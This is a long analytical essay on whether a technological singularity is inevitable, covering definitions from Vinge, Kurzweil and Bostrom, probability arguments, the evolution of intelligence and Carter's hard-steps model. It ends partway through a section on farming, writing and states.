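# Is the technological singularity inevitable, even after a collapse of civilisation?

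## What the claim says and what "inevitable" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds greater than human ones drive technological change so fast and deep that earlier ways of understanding the world no longer hold. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and philosophers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over it since. Much of the argument is about when it might begin, but some writers claim that it will begin sooner or later, whatever anyone does.

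In its strongest form, the claim is that evolution, given time, produces intelligent beings, who build industry and then machines that think better than they do. Those machines design better ones, and the singularity follows. Nobody can stop this process, because anyone who stops loses ground to someone who doesn't. On this view, only extinction would prevent the singularity, because survivors of a collapse of civilisation would start again, and their descendants would reach the same point after some centuries or millennia.

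"Singularity" and "inevitable" each have several meanings, and the plausibility of the claim depends a good deal on which ones a writer intends.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people had been confusing. Accelerating change is the idea that technology speeds up its own progress, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when something will be invented. The event horizon is the idea that we cannot foresee a future shaped by minds smarter than ours, just as nobody can predict a chess program's moves without playing as well as it does. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

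Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computing power to 2099 is predicting past the horizon and assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take it over.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, identifies acceleration, a discontinuity, and intelligence far above the human level as the three elements that careful accounts of the singularity share. A writer can accept some of these without the rest. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superhuman intelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones.

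From here on, "the singularity" means the period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change and the change outruns earlier ways of understanding the world. An intelligence explosion is a possible cause, and the one that writers propose most often, while the failure of prediction is a consequence. This definition excludes both fast growth without greater minds and a rise to superhuman intelligence so gradual that every generation can follow it. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) made the first exclusion in *Technological Singularity*, where he wrote that without superhuman intelligence we would get only "a glut of technical riches".

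The definition leaves open whose minds they are. Vinge listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since the others would remain possible if one failed. This support is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, three of the four depend on the same progress in computer hardware.

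### How the claim developed

Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, used the word "singularity" in recalling a conversation about ever faster technical progress. This progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The wording is Ulam's, and he described how things seemed without suggesting that anything had to happen. Just before this passage, he quoted von Neumann's worry that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and that entirely different things may occupy people's minds. If that happened, research would stop and the argument for a singularity would fail.

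Vinge made the idea a prediction. He first used the term on a conference panel in 1982, then in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the piece: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge expected the break to come from the creation of intelligences smarter than their makers. The 1983 piece also mentioned collapse, as a device for novelists. Vinge wrote that to set a story more than a century ahead and keep its world intelligible, "one needs a nuclear war in between".

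Later writers quote one sentence from the 1993 paper as the claim of inevitability: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Vinge's reason was that competition would defeat any ban. But the claim is conditional, and the same paper describes how the condition could fail. The philosophers and scientists who deny that machines can think might be right. Single neurons might also do far more computing than most people suppose, which would have put the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Improvement in hardware would then level off, because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) made a weaker claim still, that the singularity was "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future.

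Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued from evolution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He claimed that an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to produce the next ones, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He saw technology as one such process, continuing the biological evolution that began with the first cells. In his view, any single technique eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and overall progress keeps rising. He expected growth rates to stay finite, though the curve would look vertical to people living through it. In *The Singularity* (2001) he called the growth of intelligence "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution". Vinge never went that far; in his account, people bring the singularity about by competing.

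The part about collapse has a separate history. Vinge told the magazine Prometheus (1999) that after a crash "we could come back quite fast", provided the human race was not extinct. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said the main reason was that survivors would know what was possible, whereas people 10,000 years ago had no idea. He did not connect this to the claim that the singularity is inevitable. His 2007 talk describes a "Wheel of Time", a cycle of disasters and recoveries, and lists it among the futures without a singularity. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he thought it the most probable of those futures. He also said that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst disasters could probably kill everyone. The argument that the cycle must end at some point comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The strongest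 form of the claim therefore combines ideas from different writers, and critics who refute one of them have not necessarily refuted the others.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect advanced AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists hold that this must happen, and weak ones that it probably will. Fisher and Severini put Vinge and Kurzweil in the strong camp, along with the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft AI, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman. Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable" in 2021. Bostrom is their example of a weak transformationalist. They also divide sceptics into weak and strong. Weak sceptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, are willing to forecast the long run but think that growth curves flatten. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that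 anyone can usefully forecast that far ahead.

Fisher and Severini's main criticism is that the strong camp has to be certain that non-biological intelligence is possible and that we could recognise it, that history will keep its long-run pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They write that such certainty looks more like faith than science. The criticism seems fair against Kurzweil. It is weaker against a claim that names no date, because steady growth, or even growth with long interruptions, would also reach superhuman intelligence if such a thing is possible. An undated claim still requires that growth never stops for good. Fisher and Severini also point out that the belief can be self-fulfilling, since firms and states that think the outcome is certain will race to get there first.

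### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the singularity inevitable may mean that it will come by a given date. I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Predictions like these are proved wrong if the date passes without the event, as Good's was.

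People who call the singularity inevitable may mean that, over an unlimited future, it will happen at some point with probability one. This claim doesn't include a date.

A third possible meaning of "inevitable" is that the singularity would come in most re-runs of history. It would then be a convergent outcome, which many starting points and routes lead to, rather than a contingent one, which depends on particular events and would probably be missing if history ran again. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, allows that in a re-run the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or place, or not at all, leaving "a slow and steady trickle of invention". A singularity that is rare across re-runs could still have probability one in our own history. Even if nearly every re-run would lack toolmaking intelligence, humans do exist, and their future could still lead to a singularity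 with certainty.

Finally, "inevitable" may mean only that the singularity will come if certain conditions hold, such as superhuman minds being possible and research continuing. Vinge's famous sentence is of this type, as is a remark from a 1995 interview, quoted by Elon University, in which he called his vision "very narrow" and began it with "if we ever succeed". Conditional inevitability is the easiest kind to assert, because any outcome is inevitable given enough conditions.

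A simple example shows how much the first two meanings differ. Suppose that every year the singularity has a 1 per cent chance of beginning, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it has not begun after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. This chance approaches zero, so the singularity begins eventually with probability one. Now suppose three forecasters predict that it will begin within 30, 50 and 100 years. There is about a 37 per cent chance that all three are wrong, even though the singularity is still certain to come. Adding forecasters with later dates lowers that chance but never reduces it to zero.

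The certainty in the example depends on the yearly chance not falling too quickly. If the chance began at 1 per cent and then halved every year, the probability of the event ever happening would stay below 2 per cent, however long anyone waited. The example also assumes that there is no extinction.

An undated claim survives bad forecasts, but it is also hard to refute, because no year without a singularity contradicts it. In *Appendix L*, on Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess complains that such visions of history are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", since a person would have to stand outside history to check them. That is right about cosmic destiny, but a claim about probabilities rests on premises about evolution, economic growth, computing and recovery from disaster, and evidence bears on each of those. The difficulty also applies to sceptics. Bostrom asks people who expect that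 some difficult technology will never exist whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it is near, and whether they would still say "never" of the next 200 years, or the next 10,000. He also separates the belief that a singularity will happen from the belief, which usually accompanies it, that it will happen soon: "Logically, these two contentions are quite distinct."

### The completion conjecture

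Bostrom has given the most careful explanation of why the long run might be predictable when the short run is not. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The idea is that funding and luck affect the order in which capabilities are discovered, but not which ones are eventually discovered. Even a capability that everyone neglects will be reached, either indirectly or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

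Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. For superhuman intelligence, the first case would require a barrier of complexity, and Bostrom thinks only an unusual kind would be enough. A long series of feasible steps would only cause delay. The systems needed would have to be so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately, and the barrier would have to block every route, biological as well as digital. The second case would require something like a permanent ban on one kind of research in a world that otherwise keeps inventing.

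Even if the conjecture is true, its "if" part may be false, because research might effectively cease before the list is complete. A collapse of civilisation would only pause research if recovery followed, even after a dark age of a thousand years, but would end it otherwise. The argument therefore relies on the premise that survivors would start again to keep the "if" part true through a catastrophe.

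The conjecture is also only about what people will be able to do. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture does not include a claim about how fast anything will happen once superhuman minds exist, so inferring a singularity from it requires a further premise about speed.

### Four futures

Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families. The first is extinction, which is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise with time. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warns that such estimates may be skewed, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

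In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without ever getting far above its present level. Bostrom doubts that this pattern could last, because whatever causes the collapses must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that see it coming, yet never strong enough to kill everybody. As long as each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, and that chance does not shrink too quickly, the pattern will end "with probability one". But it may end in extinction or in a stable civilisation that advances no further, so this argument alone does not show that a singularity is inevitable.

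A plateau is a lasting levelling-off of technological development. Bostrom doubts that people will choose one, since the refusal to develop further would have to be worldwide and last for tens of thousands of years or more. But he thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might prevent further change.

The remaining family is posthumanity, a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. Bostrom describes two paths to it, a slow climb and a sudden leap, and only the leap matches what he calls the singularity hypothesis. A reader could therefore accept all his arguments against the other three families, conclude that posthumanity is likely, and still expect no singularity.

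### The argument as a chain

Written out in full, the case for a singularity that not even a collapse can prevent has six premises.

1. Where life has enough time, evolution tends to produce beings intelligent enough to develop technology.
2. Such beings sooner or later industrialise.
3. Technological growth feeds on itself, and it does not level off for good before it can produce greater-than-human intelligence.
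4. Greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and once machines have it they improve their successors fast enough to bring on a singularity.
5. Competition between people, firms and states prevents any lasting, worldwide halt.
6. If civilisation collapses and some people survive, they or their descendants rebuild industry, as many times as it takes.

If all six hold and extinction does not come first, a singularity happens eventually.

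For people alive now, the first two premises are already satisfied, because evolution on Earth has produced intelligence and intelligence has produced industry. They still matter for the wider claim about intelligent beings in general, and the premise about industry matters again after a collapse deep enough to erase the memory of machines. If a collapse does come, the other four premises must all hold. Someone who gives each of those four a 90 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about 66 per cent, before accounting for the chance of extinction. This is the estimate of a fairly confident weak transformationalist.

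## Whether evolution tends to produce technological intelligence

Life has existed on Earth for about four billion years and has produced one species that builds machines. Biologists disagree about whether evolution was likely to produce such a species or did so only through a long run of luck. Since humans already exist, the answer matters mainly for life elsewhere and for whether another such species might evolve if we died out.

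### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the "tape of life" from an early point, and thought nothing like human intelligence was at all likely to appear again. In *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022), the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver quotes Gould's description of humans as a "fortuitous and contingent outcome of thousands of linked events", any of which could have gone differently. Lineweaver agrees. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson held the same view, and wrote that evolution was bound to lead to humans only in the "banal" sense that it did so, which is equally true of an orchid or a flea.

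Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who studied some of the same fossils as Gould, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of life. He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Marsupials and placental mammals both produced sabre-toothed hunters, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight. Conway Morris argues that selection pushes life towards a limited set of designs that work, and that human-like intelligence is one of them.

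Both men could be right, because they were asking different questions. A replay of evolution might never produce *Homo sapiens* but still produce, on some other branch, an animal that does what humans do. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) regards evolution as unpredictable in its details, yet thinks new and more complex systems are bound to emerge, some of which may eventually supplant humanity. The case for a singularity requires only an animal with abilities like ours, so Gould's point about *Homo sapiens* does not refute it.

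The astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr argued about this in 1995, while debating whether to search for alien radio signals. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) reproduces the main exchanges. Sagan was looking for "the functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. He said there might be many evolutionary routes to such a creature, each unlikely, but with a substantial total probability. He also thought that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid" and that the fossil record shows a trend towards intelligence.

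Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this. Bacteria, fungi and plants never became intelligent. Of the more than 28 major groups of animals, only the chordates, which include the vertebrates, clearly produced intelligence. Octopuses and their relatives are a doubtful second case. Among chordates, high intelligence arose only in one small subdivision of the primates. Sagan answered that bacteria did evolve intelligence, because they are our ancestors. As Lineweaver notes, this misses Mayr's point, which was about the bacteria that branched off from our line and then evolved for some three billion years without becoming intelligent.

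Mayr's count is good evidence that the benefits of intelligence do not generally outweigh its drawbacks. Brains use a lot of energy and take time to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from learning. However, the premise requires only one lineage per planet to become intelligent, and a very small chance in each of millions of lineages could add up to a large chance.

### Lineweaver's case against a trend

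Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for aliens in 1960, told Lineweaver that fossils show brains growing steadily in all kinds of animals, and that even mass extinctions did not set the increase back. Lineweaver traced this belief to graphs by the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison, who compared species by their encephalisation quotient. The quotient divides brain weight by body weight raised to the power of about two-thirds or three-quarters, so that large animals do not score highly just because of their size.

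Lineweaver mainly objects that humans have the highest quotient, and anyone who picks a species' most extreme feature and traces it back through its ancestors will find a rising line. His mock graph of relative nose length rises over 200 million years and ends with the elephant, but nobody concludes from this that evolution tends towards long noses. He finds that, apart from the line leading to humans, the quotient stays flat in most groups on Jerison's graph after they branch off.

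Birds, dolphins, and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals are exceptions, since their relative brain size rose after they separated from our ancestors. Lineweaver denies that these cases are independent. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain, and genes with a long history of regulating brain growth. He argues that because its thousands of descendant species inherited the same genetic controls, some were likely to evolve larger brains. Life on another planet would not share those controls, so we can learn little about it from this convergence.

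Lineweaver also objects to Sagan's group of "functionally equivalent humans", which has one known member on Earth and excludes our closest relatives, yet which Sagan expected to include distant aliens. In an exchange of letters with the economist Robin Hanson in Inference (2022), Lineweaver argued that any group general enough to include aliens should include chimpanzees first. This is the weakest part of his case, because people can define a group by an ability instead of by ancestry. Bats, for example, belong with insects in the group of flying animals even though the bats' nearest relatives cannot fly.

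The same letter gives better evidence from several continents that drifted apart and carried separate populations of animals for tens of millions of years. Lineweaver treats these continents as natural experiments, and nothing like human intelligence appeared on the ones without human ancestors. This makes it hard to believe that such intelligence reliably arises within tens of millions of years wherever there are mammals or birds, but it doesn't show what would happen over hundreds of millions.

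### Separate origins of clever animals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like creature that lived about 320 million years ago. Crows and parrots now rival apes in many tests of intelligence, although their brains weigh at most about 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs around 400. Until recently it was unclear whether birds and mammals had inherited the circuits for complex thought from that ancestor or evolved them separately. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain contains circuits resembling those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, saw the two structures grow from different places, and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.

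Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a set of papers in *Science* that combined the two approaches. Fernando García-Moreno's team recorded when and where each type of neuron formed in the developing brains of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked much alike in birds and mammals, but they had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues compared the brains of birds with those of lizards and mice, and found similar circuits made from different types of cell. These findings are good evidence that the circuits evolved separately, but not that they evolved from scratch, because a third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls development in these regions, and birds and mammals both have neurons that damp down signals.

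Octopuses and their relatives last shared an ancestor with humans more than 550 million years ago, and that ancestor was a tiny worm-like animal. Yet octopuses solve puzzles, use tools and escape from tanks. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory, cuttlefish can recall where and under what conditions they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the brain structure that such memories depend on in mammals.

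*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines what such cases can establish about the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. Someone who didn't know about crows and octopuses might reasonably suspect that learning, memory or tool use was almost impossible to evolve. The separate origins of these abilities rule that out for any lineage that already has a nervous system. But neurons evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them from the same worm, so the origin of neurons could still have been a freak event. The abilities of crows might also rest on mechanisms that cannot develop into anything more general, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else.

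*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* supports this last doubt by challenging the usual assumption in comparative psychology that crows, octopuses and apes all converged on one general intelligence and differ mainly in how much of it they have. If that assumption is wrong, bending a wire into a hook does not necessarily show that a crow has some of the intelligence that engineering requires.

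### Why cleverness is not enough for technology

People built radio telescopes using glass, metal, mathematics and electrical theory, which earlier people had worked out and passed on. This is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what the last one knew, adds something, and passes on the result. Without it, each individual has to start from scratch, and a species can never make anything too complicated for one individual to devise in a lifetime.

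*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as largely solitary, short-lived animals that typically breed once and die, so an octopus that discovers something useful has hardly any opportunity to teach it. Crows pass on patterns of tool use, but nobody has seen them build one improvement on another until the result was more than any single crow could have invented. Dolphins live in groups and have had large brains for about 20 million years, but they have no hands and live underwater, where they cannot light a fire or smelt metal.

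Humans are the clearest evidence that intelligence alone is not enough to produce advanced technology. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and built no radio telescope until the twentieth century. Whatever made the difference accumulated outside the brain. This accumulation probably needed language, and how much the evolution of language depended on luck is also disputed. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom have argued that natural selection built up language gradually, like the eye, whereas others think it arose suddenly as a by-product of something else. If language needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, it could have been extraordinarily unlikely.

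Mills and three co-authors (2024) doubt that humans are so special. They observe, in a box on human uniqueness in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that tool use, abstraction, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour all exist in other lineages, and that anthropologists struggle to name a single trait that accounts for human technology. That makes a gradual route to technological intelligence more believable. Still, humans are the only species known to have all of these traits.

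### The selection effect

We cannot tell from the fact that humans evolved alone how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life develop such intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it. The same reasoning applies to every step humans needed on the way, such as the origin of life or the first neurons, however improbable that step was.

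The selection effect also undermines a reply Sagan made to Mayr. Sagan argued that if we can generalise from Earth, we should expect it to be an average planet, and if we can't, Mayr's argument fails too. But Earth could be typical of planets with observers and still be very unusual among planets with life.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the effect is. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers like them, so our existence is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Intelligence would then almost certainly be easy to evolve, because the first of Shulman and Bostrom's possibilities contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as the second. Few people will want to settle a question in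 biology this way. The assumption would also make people certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided they had given the idea any chance beforehand.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend looking at evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry but need not find it in octopuses, so octopus intelligence is some evidence of how readily intelligence evolves. The timing of evolutionary events can also be informative.

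### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used one such date, the appearance of humans roughly halfway through the Sun's life. Evolution depends on mutation and selection, and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to run on similar timescales. Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Since a close match between the timescales would be an odd coincidence, the remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so within the time available, often late.

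Carter proposed that the delay comes from a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so improbable that the expected waiting time for each exceeds the habitable life of the planet. Easy steps happen quickly enough to ignore.

Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average, but a planet is habitable for only 5 billion. The step will usually not happen. On the rare planets where it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in that span, because its chance per year is constant and tiny. If *n* such steps must occur in order, and all of them occur within a habitable span *T*, their dates are distributed like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The last gap is the time left after the final step.

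An observer can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from the time remaining. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about another 5 billion years. Later climate models shortened that estimate considerably, because the Sun is growing brighter. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the end of complex life 0.8 to 1.3 billion years from now. Mills and colleagues give 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the biosphere, or at least for land plants. The table shows the number of steps, *n*, for which *T*/(*n* + 1) equals the time left. Every row except Carter's assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago.

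| Time left (billion years) | Total span *T* (billion years) | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Carter, 1983) | 10 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

These numbers are rough, because they rest on a single planet and the gap varies widely around its average. With *n* hard steps, the chance that the last is over by time *t*, given that it happens within *T*, is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. For seven steps, a span of 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion left, this is 0.8⁷, so about 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Seven steps therefore remain possible, but hundreds would not fit. Carter settled on five or six in his 2007 update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, and Hanson puts the range in the literature at roughly two to ten.

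Mills and colleagues surveyed the events that other writers have proposed as hard steps. The most popular were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.87 billion that the formula predicts for five steps in 5.2 billion years. But such a close fit may be too easy to obtain when people can choose which events to list.

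We can learn little from the dates about how hard each step was. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote, Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The average time needed to open each lock ranges from 0.01 to 100 hours. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the three hardest locks will all seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour or a little more, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average.

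### How improbable the steps were

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the expected waiting times for four evolutionary transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude for each wait as equally likely, from the time a fast bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the selection effect.

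Before the update, their assumptions gave an 18 per cent probability to waiting times short enough for intelligence to have more than a 1 per cent chance of arising on Earth. Afterwards that probability was 0.03 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent with a different choice of dates. They concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it requires similar transitions on other planets. In his review for Inference, Lineweaver rejects that condition and compares the exercise to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to estimate when that shift happens on other planets.

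A more damaging problem is that the result depends heavily on the starting range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the dates in the fossil record fit a long wait and an immensely long wait equally well. If the range excluded expected waits above about 4 billion years for any transition, half of the final probability would go to cases where intelligence had a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving. They consider that limit unreasonably low because so little is known about the origin of life. That is a fair reason to allow for longer waits, but it means that their estimate of extreme rarity comes largely from ignorance.

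They also say that their conclusion would change if a second, unrelated origin of life were discovered on Earth, because that would show that the origin of life was not astronomically hard. Multicellular life has arisen more than 40 times, so by the same reasoning that step was not astronomically hard.

### Whether the steps were waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that low oxygen is an obvious reason. For about half of Earth's history the air contained almost no oxygen, and the level became stable near its present value only 420 to 400 million years ago. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of the present amount, and open fires need nearly 88 per cent. The planet has therefore been suitable for humans for about 9 per cent of its existence. Complex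 cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it.

On this account, there may be no hard steps. Each transition happened reasonably soon, in geological terms, after conditions allowed it, and humans evolved late because the conditions they needed arose late. Mills and colleagues think the oxygen may have been bound to build up eventually once photosynthesis had evolved.

They must also explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once, and they offer several possibilities. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out, leaving no recognisable trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants, but the group has only three known species. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know it had existed. The first lineage to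 make a transition may also block later ones by taking up the available space or changing the environment. For instance, early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They ran a version of their model in which intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, and land vertebrates were impossible until oxygen rose. Fast transitions became more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60 per cent of the probability to cases where the chance of intelligence was below one in a trillion. This result has the same weakness as the main one, since it uses the same wide range of starting assumptions. The argument of Mills and colleagues also has an unsolved problem. If the rise of oxygen needed lucky geology, intelligence would still be improbable, but for geological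 rather than biological reasons, and nobody knows whether Earth's pace was typical. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they have shown that his inference from the late arrival of humans is much less secure than it looked, because he had dismissed a credible alternative.

Catastrophes may also explain the delay. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include disasters that undo an earlier evolutionary step. On planets where intelligence evolves, the steps that disasters can undo will tend to have happened in quick succession, because a longer gap leaves more time for a disaster to reverse them.

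### If humans died out

If humans went extinct, life, photosynthesis, complex cells and animals would all remain unless the disaster was very severe, so four of the five popular candidates would not have to happen again. Lineweaver's objection about shared ancestry also does not apply here, because any successor on Earth would inherit the same brain-building genes that helped birds and dolphins.

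Lineweaver calls the belief that another animal would develop human-like intelligence in our place the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the 1968 film in which apes become dominant once nuclear war has destroyed human civilisation. He thinks it is wrong because it treats intelligence as a vacant role that other animals would evolve to fill. He asks which animal would have filled that role 500 million years ago.

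People who find the hypothesis plausible can reply that humans have kept competitors out. Shulman and Bostrom note that our ancestors and relatives filled the role of dominant tool-user and that all other hominids are gone. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominids, including in Neanderthals. This explains why there is no second technological species today, but not the apparent absence of one in the hundreds of millions of years before hominids. Mills and colleagues point out that traces of an industrial civilisation that old might be impossible to recognise, but nobody has found any.

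Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. If there was none, apes that outlived humans would have a fairly easy path to technological intelligence. If there was one, it might well have been language.

The estimates above leave between 0.8 and 1.9 billion years, though conditions could become too harsh for large land animals well before the end. The calculations here use a middle estimate of 1 billion years and assume that the missing step has a constant chance of happening each year. If its expected wait is 400 million years, roughly the time from the arrival of modern oxygen levels to the arrival of humans, the chance that it happens again is about 92 per cent. If it is a hard step, with an expected wait longer than the 5.2 billion years of Earth's habitable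 life, the chance is below 18 per cent. With an expected wait of 100 billion years, the chance is 1 per cent. Present evidence does not exclude any of these values, so replacement by another species is a real possibility but cannot be relied on.

The starting point for a successor species would also depend on what had killed the humans. People live on every continent and in almost every climate, so a disaster that killed them all would probably kill the other great apes too, whereas a disease specific to humans might spare them. A successor species might have to start from something like the small-brained mammal that was the common ancestor of humans and dolphins. Our own line took about 85 million years to get from that ancestor to radio telescopes, roughly a tenth of even the shortest estimate of the time remaining. Recovery would be much easier for human survivors, because they would still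 have language and hands.

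## Whether intelligent societies tend to industrialise

Our ancestors had language and hands for at least tens of thousands of years before anyone built a factory. If *Homo sapiens* is 250,000 years old, which is in the middle of the range that fossils suggest, people lived by hunting and gathering alone for about 95 per cent of that time. Powered factories have existed for about 0.1 per cent of it.

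Intelligent societies might still industrialise eventually, and the argument for an inevitable singularity requires only that. One way to test this is to count how often each step towards industry happened in societies that had no contact with one another.

### Farming, writing and states

Farming began separately in many places. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies obtain food, reports at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and archaeologists have proposed several more. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* puts the number at a dozen.

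The oldest domestic cereals are 12,000 to 11,000 years old. After more than 200,000 years without farms, peoples on several continents took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, so something had probably changed for all of them. The ecologist Peter Richerson and his colleagues think it was the climate. *The Prehistory of Potyviruses*, a study of plant viruses, summarises their argument that the weather varied too much during the last ice age for anyone to domesticate crops, and became unusually stable about 11,500 years ago. Farming would then have appeared late because the right conditions did, like complex life in Mills and colleagues' account of oxygen.

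The climate cannot be the whole explanation. The world was also warm about 125,000 years ago, when our species already existed, but archaeologists have found no farms of that age. *Let's go fishing* reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. Still, farming arose independently around eleven times, so it is clearly a convergent outcome, at least for modern humans in a climate like today's.

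Archaeologists usually count about six regions where people formed states without an existing state to copy: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. People invented writing independently only in western Eurasia, east Asia and Mesoamerica. The Inca ran an empire without writing, keeping records on knotted cords.

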